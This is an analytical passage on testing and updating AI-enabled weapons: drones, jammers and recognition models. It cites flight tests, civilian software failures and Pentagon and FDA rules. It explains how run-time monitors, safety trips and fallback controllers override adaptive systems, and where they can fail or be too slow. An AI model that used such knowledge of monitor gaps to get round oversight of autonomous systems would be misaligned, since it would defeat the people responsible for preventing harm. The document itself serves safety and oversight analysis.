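Engineers usually protect an adaptive system with several layers of safeguards. The first is a bound on what the system may change, such as the ceiling on k or the limits NASA placed on its networks' weights. Such bounds can also reduce performance. In the F-15 tests, one pitch weight generally reached its limit, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suggest that a higher limit might have improved the handling.

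The second layer is a run-time monitor, a separate and simpler program that checks the adaptive system's output and can override it. The F-15 had one called a floating limiter. The networks could issue small commands at any speed within a window that moved slowly to follow them, which allowed large, gradual adjustments for a frozen tail. If a command moved faster than the window, the limiter slowed it down. If the command stayed at the window's edge or crossed an outer boundary, the whole research system switched off and the aircraft's normal controls took over. Bomben and colleagues found that the limiter did not trip during normal flying but disengaged the system a few times during aggressive manoeuvres.

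A monitor has to act while the fallback controller can still recover. In the scalar example with U = 10 and a = 2, the fallback can bring back any error below 5. Suppose the adaptive controller fails in the worst way, by pushing at full thrust in the wrong direction, and the monitor needs T seconds to notice and switch. The error then has to be smaller than

(U/a) · (2e^(−aT) − 1)

when the failure begins. If T is 0.1 seconds, this comes to 3.2 instead of 5. If T is 0.35 seconds, it is about zero, which means that even a drone flying perfectly could be beyond saving by the time the fallback took over. A fast, unstable missile has a large a, so its monitor has to be correspondingly quick.

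Switching can also be dangerous, because the fallback controller takes over an aircraft that the adaptive controller had trimmed for damage. NASA limited the frozen tail to 4 degrees from its normal position partly because a sudden return to the ordinary controls at a larger angle would have jolted the aircraft too violently. The test pilots also flew their formation wider than usual in case the system disengaged. In a damaged missile, the fixed controller may be unable to handle the damage, which would leave the monitor without a safe fallback.

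Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* describes a newer system that corrects a baseline controller in real time. Lockheed flew the system on a large aircraft with the US Air Force Test Pilot School and presents it mainly as a way to speed up flight testing, since engineers can correct the controls without landing first. A test crew can stop the experiment if something goes wrong, which the user of a missile usually cannot do.

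Jammers and recognition models have fallbacks too. A jammer can return to its library of prepared countermeasures, and a drone can reload the weights that testers approved. Deciding when to do so is harder. A monitor might run the approved recognition model alongside the adapted one and switch back if the share of objects the adapted model labels "truck" jumps from 5% to 60%. That would catch a collapse, but it could also switch back when the adapted model correctly detects a convoy in fog that the approved model had been missing, because the monitor has no independent way to check the labels. Resetting the model every few minutes avoids this decision but discards everything it has learned, good or bad.

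## How do updates change the way a fleet's systems interact?

A retrained quadcopter operates alongside other quadcopters, jammers, interceptors, and the software that assigns targets. These systems respond to one another, so an update to one can change the others' results. For example, a drone that has not been updated may start wasting its attacks because the drone beside it has a new model.

### Non-stationarity

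Suppose two quadcopters search the same valley. Let s be the situation (where the drones and trucks are), a_i the action of drone i, a_others the actions of every other system, and s′ the situation that follows. The terrain and the laws of physics fix the probabilities P(s′ | s, a_i, a_others). But drone i controls only its own action, so what it experiences is an average over whatever the others might do:

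P_i(s′ | s, a_i) = Σ π_others(a_others | s) · P(s′ | s, a_i, a_others)

The sum is over the others' possible actions. π_others is their policy, the probability that they take each action in situation s.

Updating one drone's model can make another drone less effective. Suppose two drones are attacking trucks in a valley, and the first heads for the nearest truck. If the second drone picks the same truck, there is a 50% chance that it destroys the truck before the first drone arrives, which wastes the first drone's attack. The second drone's old model picks that truck 20% of the time, so the first drone wastes 0.2 × 50% = 10% of its attacks. The second drone then gets a new model that scores nearby trucks higher, and it picks that truck 60% of the time. The first drone now wastes 30% of its attacks, although its own weights and the valley have not changed.

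The first drone's environment is therefore non-stationary, so its past results may be a poor guide to future ones. Researchers mostly study this in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error at once. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that an environment may be stationary in principle but non-stationary as each agent experiences it, and that the effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) adds that an agent's expected results can change even if its own policy stays fixed. Periodic retraining has the same effect, but in a jump at each release.

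This complicates the check described earlier, in which engineers rerun old video to find out why a weapon's results have changed. The first drone's model would score every old frame as before, so the engineers would correctly conclude that the surroundings had changed. But they would need a record of which version the second drone carried to discover that their own side's update had caused the change.

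### Two jammers that respond to each other

Small changes can build up when two systems keep responding to each other. Imagine two friendly aircraft with jammers from different makers. Each jammer treats a rise in radio noise as enemy activity and raises its own power. For each unit of extra noise that jammer A hears, it adds a units to what jammer B hears, and B answers each of those with b units. After one round trip, a disturbance of size x has become

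ab · x

so it fades only if ab is below 1.

At first a and b are both 0.9. Each maker then retrains its jammer to respond more strongly to faint signals, which raises its number to 1.08, and tests the new version alongside the other maker's old one. In each test the product is 1.08 × 0.9 = 0.972, so disturbances still fade, both new versions pass, and the air force fields them together.

| Versions in use | ab | Disturbance after ten round trips |
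|---|---|---|
| Both old | 0.81 | 12% of its original size |
| One new, one old | 0.972 | 75% |
| Both new | 1.166 | 466% |

Neither maker made a mistake in its test, but the results contained a warning. A disturbance that used to halve in about three round trips now took about 24 to do so. A tester who recorded only a pass would have missed this warning. The order of release also matters. If the air force had fielded A's new version first, B's maker would have tested against that version and found the problem.

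Real jammers have limited power, so the growth would stop once both reached full power, although by then they might be drowning out friendly radios. A real jammer might also ignore small changes in noise, or its operator might switch it off. In a learned model, the value of a can vary. It might be 0.9 for the kinds of noise in the training data and 2 for unfamiliar noise, so a test result holds only near the test conditions. Larger groups are harder to keep stable. If ten identical jammers each respond equally to the other nine, disturbances fade only when the response to each neighbour is below 1/9, or about 0.11. The model shows that two updates that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but not how often fielded weapons form such loops.

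### Agents trained together and apart

Experiments with learning agents suggest how badly a new partner can disrupt a team. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two agents must agree on one of three recipes without communicating. Agents trained together succeeded 100% of the time with each other but only 18.75% of the time with agents from other training runs. Some pairs failed even when both agents had settled on the same recipe, probably because each had learned signals that worked only with its original partner.

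The researchers also trained agents against partners whose policies they had frozen. These agents' success rates fell by only 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. Developers who train two weapons together in a simulator could likewise freeze one while the other learns. Otherwise, each weapon might come to rely on the other's quirks, which retraining could remove.

Other experiments found little or no such problem. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, in a cooperative game in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026). They wrote 22 variants of the training code and kept the 11 that produced competent players. Agents averaged 4.85 points with partners from a different variant and 4.89 with partners from another run of the same variant, a difference well within the margin of error. In *Learning to Drive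 in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), separately trained driving agents also did about as well with one another as with their own partners.

Lanes and traffic rules may explain the driving result, since they let every driver predict much of what the others will do. The cooking agents had no such rules. A fleet with fixed altitudes, search areas and spacing would be more like the driving agents, so retraining one of its drones should disturb the others less.

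Agents trained against each other can get worse against other opponents while their results against each other stay level. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents to compete for tiles on a 10-by-10 grid. After 8,000 games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against a player that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training opponent stayed near 50% throughout, because each agent was specialising in beating the other. When Singh replaced the opponent with a random player in a fifth of the training games, the win rate against random play averaged 77.1% over ten runs.

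The game is tiny and the collapse from 73.5% comes from a single run, so the exact figures mean little for weapons. But a developer might retrain an interceptor and a simulated attack drone against each other in the same way. The score between them could then stay level while both got worse against real opponents. Occasional tests against a fixed opponent would reveal this.

An agent that adapts can recover from a change of partner. In *CooT* (2025), an agent that adjusts to its partner's recent behaviour needed 3.67 games on average, and never more than six, to regain its usual score after a sudden switch. A drone that explodes on its first attack can't adapt over several attempts, though its crew may be able to.

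### What the systems send each other

An update can also disrupt a fleet through the data its systems exchange. In *HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026), vehicles and roadside units pooled data from their laser scans to detect traffic. They could share either finished detections, which are boxes with labels and scores, or features, which are numbers a model computes partway through its work. Features contain more detail, but another model may misinterpret them.

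In one test, a vehicle received data from three units, one whose model had been trained jointly with the vehicle's and two whose models had been trained separately. All the models had the same design and training dataset. Sharing features produced an average precision of 42 out of 100, compared with 50 for sharing finished detections. The separately trained models had also learned to work alone, which may account for part of the difference. The highest score, 58, came when the vehicle checked each sender first. It tried to decode the sender's features, compared the result with the sender's own detections, and used the features only if the two agreed.

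Other experiments also show that incompatible features can do harm. *STAMP* (2025) found that sharing them could make an agent perform worse than it did alone. *CoDS* (2025) reports that mixing different models without aligning them usually lowered performance by 10 to 30 points, although a few combinations still benefited.

Retraining changes a model's internal numbers even when the boxes it draws around objects look much the same, so updates should disrupt drones less if they exchange finished detections rather than those numbers. A score of 0.7 from the new version still may not mean what 0.7 meant before, and the software that ranks targets would have to account for the difference. *TeamTR* (2026) describes a way to prepare a replacement agent for a team of language models. Before the swap, engineers collect 500 situations that the old team encountered and train the new agent to imitate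 its predecessor's outputs on them until the two agents' outputs differ only slightly. This is a form of distillation, so the new agent also learns some of the old one's mistakes.

### Mixed versions

Updates rarely reach every weapon at once. If a force uses quadcopters, jammers and target-ranking software, with four versions of each in service, a team with one of each can have any of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. A fifth version of the quadcopter's model adds 16 more. Five types of system with four versions each give 1,024 combinations. Many would never occur in practice, and which ones do may depend on what a unit has in its storeroom.

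Mixed software versions caused a failure at Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders, but the eighth kept the old code. The new code gave a new meaning to a flag, a marker attached to certain orders. On the eighth server the flag still started a defective old function, which kept sending orders without checking how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* quotes the official finding that Knight had no written procedure requiring anyone to review the installation.

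The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The failure did not involve machine learning, but a similar mismatch could occur between a drone and its ground station if only one of them received an update that changed the meaning of a code.

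### One version everywhere

Loading the same release onto every weapon avoids mixed versions, but it also gives every weapon the same faults. Suppose five drones pass over a truck and each has a 10% chance of missing it. If their errors were independent, all five would miss it about once in 100,000 passes. With identical weights and similar camera angles, they could all miss it nearly 10% of the time. Using several versions would help, but much less than if their errors were independent, because retrained versions usually share many weaknesses.

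The largest recent example of a shared fault came from the security company CrowdStrike, whose software runs on Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company added a feature in February 2024 that expected 21 inputs, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. Tests and several early updates passed because they accepted any value for the missing input, so the software never tried to read it. On 19 July, a new file required a specific value for that input, and the computers crashed when the software tried to read it.

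Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The update contained configuration data rather than a learned model, but it triggered an existing fault in code that hadn't changed for months. An updated target library could similarly trigger a fault in a drone's unchanged software.

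Tesla had a smaller fleet-wide fault in October 2021, when it released new software to drivers in an early-access programme for its driver-assistance system. According to the company's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the release interrupted communication between two chips when a car woke from standby. The neural networks that process video then ran less consistently, though their weights were not at fault, and gave false speeds for nearby vehicles. This could make the car warn of a collision or brake for no reason.

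Drivers began reporting the problem the next morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled pending installations and switched off emergency braking or restored older software on affected cars. It began sending a corrected version on Monday. The recall covered 11,728 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

These cases show how quickly one release can spread a fault across a civilian fleet, but not how often weapons have such faults. Weapons may also be harder to fix. Tesla recovered quickly because drivers noticed the braking and the company could fix their cars remotely. A drone stored in a crate has no driver to notice a fault, and a crew may not find out if its drone attacks the wrong vehicle.

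### New interactions at machine speed

Charles Perrow attributed some accidents to unplanned interactions and to problems that spread before anyone can intervene. An update can create such interactions even with parts it didn't change.

In August 2025, a software update to the American company Waymo's robotaxis made an older feature unsafe, though the feature itself had not changed. The feature kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the update changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting behind a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The fault affected 3,067 vehicles and led to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

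An update can also change how identical vehicles interact. In 2024 Waymo added a feature that made its cars honk if another car reversed too close to them. The company told CBS News that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it had not expected so much honking in its own parking lots, where dozens of cars with the same software manoeuvred around each other, sometimes at 4 a.m. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that the cars were still honking after a first fix. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) makes the general point that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe.

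The danger of such an interaction depends heavily on its speed. If the two new jammers take a tenth of a second for each round trip, a disturbance grows a hundredfold in 3 seconds, before an operator is likely to understand what is happening. If a person had to approve each response and a round trip took one minute, the same growth would take half an hour. Knight's system sent about 1,500 orders per second. Waymo's school-bus fault lasted for weeks but did little damage, because one car's mistake did not cause mistakes by other cars.

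Most attack drones in Ukraine are more like the Waymo cars in this respect, because each has its own pilot and rarely responds directly to other drones. Perrow's warning applies more strongly to jammers, air defences and swarms, which respond to other machines within seconds.

### Frozen fleets, enemies and people

Weapon systems can interact in unexpected ways even when none of their models change. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the jet as an incoming anti-radar missile, and that the jet's identification equipment was probably not working. The Patriot classified targets by fixed rules, so learning and retraining played no part in the accident.

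New Russian tactics also change a Ukrainian drone's environment, even if Ukraine freezes all its software, because "the others" in the formula for non-stationarity include Russian drivers, jammers and drones. But an army knows, and can choose, when its own updates will arrive. It can also tell crews which versions their neighbours are using, which should make those updates less disruptive.

Human units change their behaviour too, and other units have to adjust. Biswas and colleagues had 25 people play the cooking game with an agent trained to expect adaptive partners. These teams delivered the dish in 79.6% of games, compared with 52.0% for teams with the strongest of the other agents, and they tended to improve as they played. People can usually explain a change of habit to the unit beside them, and they seldom all change at once. But a software release can alter thousands of drones in one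 night, and its developers may not know everything that changed.

No military appears to have publicly blamed an accident on an interaction between updated models, so the evidence that such interactions are dangerous currently comes from mathematics, experiments in games and civilian failures. The lack of reported accidents is only weak evidence that the risk is small, since militaries often keep investigations secret and a one-way drone destroys its own software on impact.

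### Staged updates and limits on interaction

After July 2024, CrowdStrike changed its release process, mainly by sending each new file to a small group of computers first, then to successively larger groups. It monitors how the computers are running at each stage and can withdraw the file if there is a problem. The same approach would work for drones that can report back.

A staged release can miss faults that appear only when two updated systems meet. If 10% of drones have the new version and drones pair up at random, both have it in 1% of pairs. If 50% have it, both do in 25% of pairs. Updating every drone and jammer in one unit is therefore better than scattering the same number of updates across the army. Even so, faults that appear only in rare situations can escape notice. Waymo's August 2025 release was in broad use by mid-September, but the first known school-bus error came on 22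 September. Staging also keeps different versions in service together for longer.

Limiting how strongly each system responds to others can help regardless of which versions are in use. If every jammer's response has to stay below 1, the product for any two jammers is also below 1. The version with a response of 1.08 would then fail its test immediately, and testers would not need to find the other maker's latest jammer. The limit also rules out some useful combinations whose product is below 1, such as 1.08 with 0.9.

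*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) recommends checking a new component's compatibility before activating it, because other software may call it using outdated assumptions or lack rules for its new actions. An update can also leave the system unable to return to the old version or stop safely. Rolling back only part of a fleet can create a combination of versions that nobody has tried, such as quadcopters returned to version 7 with jammers still on version 9. It is safer to record which versions worked together and restore them as a set.

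## Can testing keep pace with retraining?

Suppose testers want to show that a new version of the quadcopter's software attacks the wrong object in fewer than one attack in a thousand. They fly practice attacks, and every one goes as it should. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of n successes in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Once that chance drops to 5%, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. This takes

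n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

trials, or 2,995 for a rate of one in a thousand. If the developers release a new version every two weeks and the testers start from nothing each time, they have to fly 214 practice attacks a day, weekends included.

That figure assumes no failures. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials, and even a good weapon may well have one. A weapon that fails once in 2,000 attacks, half the rate the standard allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Frequent releases also make it more likely that a bad version passes. Suppose the developers submit 26 versions a year, and each fails just over once in a thousand attacks. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 74% chance that at least one reaches the troops.

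The trials also have to be independent. Three thousand video frames from 30 flights are not 3,000 trials, because neighbouring frames look alike. If each flight supplies m frames and errors within a flight have a correlation of ρ, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With 100 frames per flight and ρ = 0.2, the 3,000 frames are worth about 144.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system may meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and enemy action. Testing a random sample of future missions would be enough, but nobody can draw such a sample, partly because the enemy chooses some of the conditions.

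A computer can run 3,000 labelled images through a recognition model in minutes, but 3,000 practice attacks could occupy a test range for months. Whether testing can keep pace with retraining therefore depends on how much of the evidence has to come from flight tests.

### When evidence about the old version still counts

Testers do not always have to start from nothing. Let f_old and f_new be the failure rates of the two versions under the same conditions, and let r be the negative flip rate, the share of cases in which only the new version is wrong. Then

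f_new ≤ f_old + r

because every failure of the new version is either one that the old version shared or a new one. If years of use have shown that version 7 fails in fewer than one case in 2,000, and version 8 adds new errors in fewer than one in 2,000, then version 8 fails in fewer than one in 1,000. Showing that r is this small takes 5,990 comparisons without a new error. The testers can make them on recorded video, and analysts need to check only the cases where the two versions disagree.

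This works well for small changes, such as compiling the same weights for a slightly different processor, but badly for retraining. In the image-recognition experiments described earlier, retraining produced new errors on roughly 2% to 9% of images. If a retrained version makes new errors on 3% of images, testers cannot assume that a failure rate of one in a thousand claimed for the old version still holds. An attack depends on many frames, so far fewer than 3% of attacks might go wrong, but the testers would have to show that separately.

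The inequality also assumes that conditions have not changed since the tests. If the enemy has repainted its trucks since then, f_old is out of date even for the old version. Recorded video also cannot show how a new version steers, because once that version turns differently, the recording no longer matches what its camera would see.

Test evidence is easier to keep for parts that the update didn't change. A Department of Defense guidebook recommends code isolation, separating safety-critical software from the rest so that changes to noncritical parts need less testing. In the quadcopter, isolation could preserve the evidence that the warhead will not arm close to the launch crew. It would not shorten the tests of a new recognition model, because that model affects what the drone hits and can hardly count as noncritical. The guidebook also warns that a modular design can hide connections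 between parts, so testers still have to fly the assembled weapon occasionally.

### From stored images to live attacks

Testing an update usually begins with a regression test set, a stored collection of labelled cases. Developers compare the old and new versions on these cases before deciding whether to block the release. They might accept a new version that misses a few more trucks, but not one that labels any ambulance as a truck. Most of this process can be automated. The weakness of a regression test set is that developers who see the results of every release gradually tune their models to it.

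The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) calls for independent test data that contain no training images and that testers withhold from the developers. The data should cover both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The manual also encourages testers to add to the data over time and to check whether compressing a model for a particular processor has changed its performance.

In simulation, the new version steers a virtual drone, so testers can see what its decisions lead to. They can run thousands of missions overnight, including ones too dangerous to fly. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) cautions that a simulation may miss important failures unless it runs the weapon's actual software on the intended processor. Learned models can also react to details that people would ignore, so a simulated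 valley may look realistic to an engineer but still cause the drone's model to make mistakes. Suppose one real mission in 200 involves a kind of smoke that the simulator does not reproduce, and the drone always fails in it. A million simulated missions would not reveal these failures, even though they alone would put the failure rate at five times the permitted level.

Developers can then run the new version beside the old one, which is called shadow mode. Both receive live video, but only the old version's output reaches the operator, so nobody is harmed if the new version makes a mistake. Ukraine's DELTA system receives so much drone video that a new version could process 3,000 streams in about a day. The comparison could run on the ground, so the drones would not have to carry both models. People would still have to work out which version was right when the two disagreed. Shadow mode also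 does not test how the new version flies, because that version controls nothing.

In a staged release, the new version controls real attacks for the first time, but only in part of the fleet. If the first 300 drones all perform correctly, the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, which is ten times the target. Any failure at this stage is an attack on the wrong object, so staging is a poor substitute for the earlier tests.

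Field monitoring continues after the whole fleet has the update, but it is slow to detect rare failures. Suppose the fleet makes 200 attacks a week and the new version fails three times in a thousand instead of once. Three failures will take five weeks on average to occur, even if crews recognise and report them all. On a two-week update cycle, two newer versions will have come out by then. Monitoring is better at detecting common changes, such as a sudden rise in how often operators reject the objects the model marks.

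If monitoring finds a serious problem, the developers can roll back to an earlier version of the model. That version's test results then apply again, so a well-tested old version has value beyond its accuracy.

### What the Pentagon requires after fielding

The US military has had written rules on much of this since December 2024, when its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a manual for operational testing, in which troops use a weapon under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense requires such testing to keep pace with the model's "development cadence" and continue after fielding. Each programme manager must set criteria that trigger new tests of a fielded system. Test plans must state when and how often developers train the models, what regression testing follows, and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. Test organisations must also help detect data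 drift promptly and support ways of reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode.

The manual sets no minimum number of trials and no deadline for testing an update. A programme that chose very high thresholds for retesting might satisfy its wording but rarely test a new version with troops.

The two guidebooks are advice for developmental testers, who check whether a system works as its engineers intended. In the February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense describes fixed test configurations as "a thing of the past" and concludes that evaluators' judgements must apply beyond the version they tested. After developers deliberately change a fielded model, testers may have to update the test data and validate both the data and the model again. The military would therefore have to keep test teams and equipment that it would normally reduce or close once a weapon was in service. The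 department expects this to increase costs and lengthen schedules, and notes that the armed services had not yet published procedures for validating machine-learning models.

The September 2025 guidebook covers systems that learn while in use in more detail. A test result describes such a system only as it was when tested. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Testers would need to find out whether it now also avoids harmless brown ground. The guidebook recommends continuing to test weapons after the military accepts them, using data from the field, realistic exercises and red teams, which are groups that play the enemy. It recommends this because complete testing before deployment is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are rare. It also acknowledges that contracts and current policy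 do not always support continuous testing.

Some useful checks need no trials. In system-theoretic process analysis, engineers trace how a command that comes too late, too early or not at all could lead to an accident. The same guidebook describes a team that did this before test flights of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory safety reviews, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. A team could repeat such an analysis for an update much faster than flying 2,995 missions, though it would produce a list of hazards, not a failure rate.

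The Department of Defense's developmental test office does not yet have an approved policy of its own on testing AI and refers testers to guidance in the meantime, according to the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*.

Beyrodt (2023) was much less hopeful in *Test Design Policies and Practices*, a Navy test briefing from sixteen months before the manual appeared, which stated that continuous operational testing of a system with AI "is not executable". The briefing instead put operational testing at the point when a capability is delivered and added regression testing of the AI to follow-on tests.

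Whether this contradicts the manual depends on what "keeping pace" means. Automated regression tests for every release, with a trial by troops once or twice a year, would be consistent with both. If every two-week version needs its own operational test, Beyrodt is almost certainly right, because the manual requires testing to keep pace but does not provide the extra crews, aircraft and range time this would take.

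### Changing the software between flights

The X-62A, a modified F-16, shows how quickly a team can change learned software and fly it again. The US Air Force Test Pilot School uses the aircraft to test agents, programs trained to fly it. During 12 flights in December 2022, engineers switched between two projects' software in minutes. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported that one of the teams could update its agents with data from a flight and fly them again within hours.

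The dogfighting project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests*, 2024). During that testing, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, or nearly 5,000 per flight (Kohler, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, 2024). By the end, AI agents were flying mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, passing as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour.

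Much of the checking took place on the ground. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how teams tested agents first in a software simulation, then in one that included real hardware, and then in flight. In the air, the crew's safety did not depend on the agents, because the X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that engineers proved in the late 1990s and did not change when they added machine learning. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, it disconnects the agent, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The Air Current quotes the school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, as saying that every test flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves but never had to during the dogfights.

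Engineers could replace an agent overnight because the tests of the safety trips still applied. But the trips protect the aircraft and its crew. Their limits on height and acceleration can stop a dive into the ground, but they can't help decide whether the aircraft ahead is a fighter or an airliner. The team also trained and tested its agents to obey combat training rules and keep a clear line of fire. DefenseScoop quotes the Pentagon as saying that this came "in advance of formal verification methods", so the team had test results for these rules but no proof that an agent would always follow them.

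Later projects put more agents through the same process. For Have Remy in 2025, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents to dodge simulated missiles. Engineers selected the best through increasingly realistic simulations, and students at the school flew at least five of them in about six flights. Aerospace America reports that the agents mostly did what the crews expected, but one turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which lifted the crew out of their seats. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that agents used a real infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts over eight flights in April 2026.

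These numbers are far too small to establish a low failure rate. The Aviationist (2026) reports more than 100 test points for Have Remy. Even if these had been 100 perfect trials of one unchanged agent, they would have shown only that it failed less than about 3% of the time. Twenty-seven perfect intercepts could not rule out a failure rate of 10%. The Have Remy team had a different goal. It wanted to know whether skills learned in simulation would carry over to a real aircraft, and a few dozen flights can answer that.

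The manual would not cover some of these agents in any case, because it excludes reinforcement learning, or trial and error in simulation, until test procedures for it mature. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how the company, which took part in the dogfighting project, trains its agents this way. AI-controlled flight is also no longer limited to a single special aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had controlled one of several F-16s converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

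### Fewer overseers and faster adoption

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office oversees operational testing of major weapons programmes, but the armed services' own test agencies conduct most of the trials, so the cut reduces outside scrutiny more than it reduces the number of trials. The office also wrote the manual and decides whether programmes on its oversight list may depart from it. A cheap drone might not be on that list, but for programmes that are, frequent updates would give the smaller staff more such decisions to make.

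In January 2026, Hegseth directed the department to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release. This deadline is aimed at commercial products such as language models. It doesn't apply to a recognition model that a contractor trained on military footage, because that model has no public release date. But the order also created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could affect weapons. The order lists testing and certification among the obstacles to faster adoption. The manual is department policy, not statute, so the board could presumably waive parts of it.

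New Pentagon software guidance took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's organisations must verify an AI capability's performance before deployment and monitor it continuously in use. A person must approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions, and development teams must record which models and datasets they used to generate or test software. The rules apply across the department, so they could plausibly cover a drone's onboard software, but Harper does not mention weapons. The reported provisions deal mostly with AI that helps to write code, so their effect on a retrained recognition model is uncertain.

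### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical software. A model that finds tumours in scans can improve as hospitals supply more images, but a manufacturer would normally need a new review for each significant change. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan has three parts:

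- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing against set pass marks and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of those changes

If a new version stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission. A change outside the plan, such as a new medical use, generally needs a fresh review.

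A plan for the quadcopter might let developers retrain its model to recognise existing types of military vehicle under new paint or nets. It could require testing the new version on 3,000 varied images of ambulances, buses and tractors, none of which it may mark as military. It could also limit how many trucks the model misses, and require 50 practice attacks and a notice telling crews what had changed. Adding a new type of target would fall outside the plan. Testers could check most of this in days, and the military would have decided which changes were acceptable before it urgently needed one.

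Such a plan would be harder to apply in war than in medicine. A biopsy can later confirm whether a model was right about a tumour, but a drone crew may never learn what it hit. An enemy, unlike a tumour, can also disguise itself to defeat the next version of a model. The most urgent military updates may respond to something nobody foresaw, and a plan broad enough to allow them all would hardly restrict the developers. A defence ministry also approves weapons it wants to use, whereas the FDA is independent of the companies it regulates.

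Aviation regulators have so far been more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that developers train before use and leaves out those that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, from "learning" ones, and addresses learned systems first. Manufacturers can still update a learned model, but must show that the new version is safe before it flies.

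Trials alone could never show that a large airliner meets civil aviation's safety standards. Any failure that would cause a catastrophe must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this through trials would take three billion flight hours without a failure. Manufacturers instead rely on analysis, backup systems and strict control of changes, all of which are easier when the software stays the same.

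That approach would suit the quadcopter's arming code and its rule for abandoning an attack, which don't need to change whenever the enemy repaints a truck. It would suit the recognition model less well, because slow approval would give the enemy's disguises longer to work. A military could require full approval for any change to the arming code but retrain the recognition model under a predetermined plan. If a disguise appeared that the plan didn't cover, crews would have to keep using the old model and identify trucks by eye until testers had checked the new one.

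## What does Directive 3000.09 require when a fielded weapon changes?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires some testing for almost any change to a fielded autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. It requires new approval from senior officials only for certain autonomous weapons, and only when a change takes the weapon outside what those officials approved before. Most retraining probably doesn't require new approval, but the directive doesn't define how large a change must be to require it.

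The directive does not cover some of the systems described earlier. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms, such as the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles, and systems that are not weapons, which presumably include Project Maven's image-analysis models. The rules below therefore do not apply to the American retraining cycle with the clearest public figures. In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, a new Maven model might need much the same scrutiny as a new model in a drone.

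### Senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three top officials before formal development and again before fielding, a process called senior review. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. Before fielding, the officials check, among other things, that tests have covered what an enemy might realistically do, that operators can understand the weapon's limits, and that lawyers have completed their review.

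A modified version of an approved weapon has to go through both reviews again if any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments where it is meant to operate
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that the enemy is expected to use

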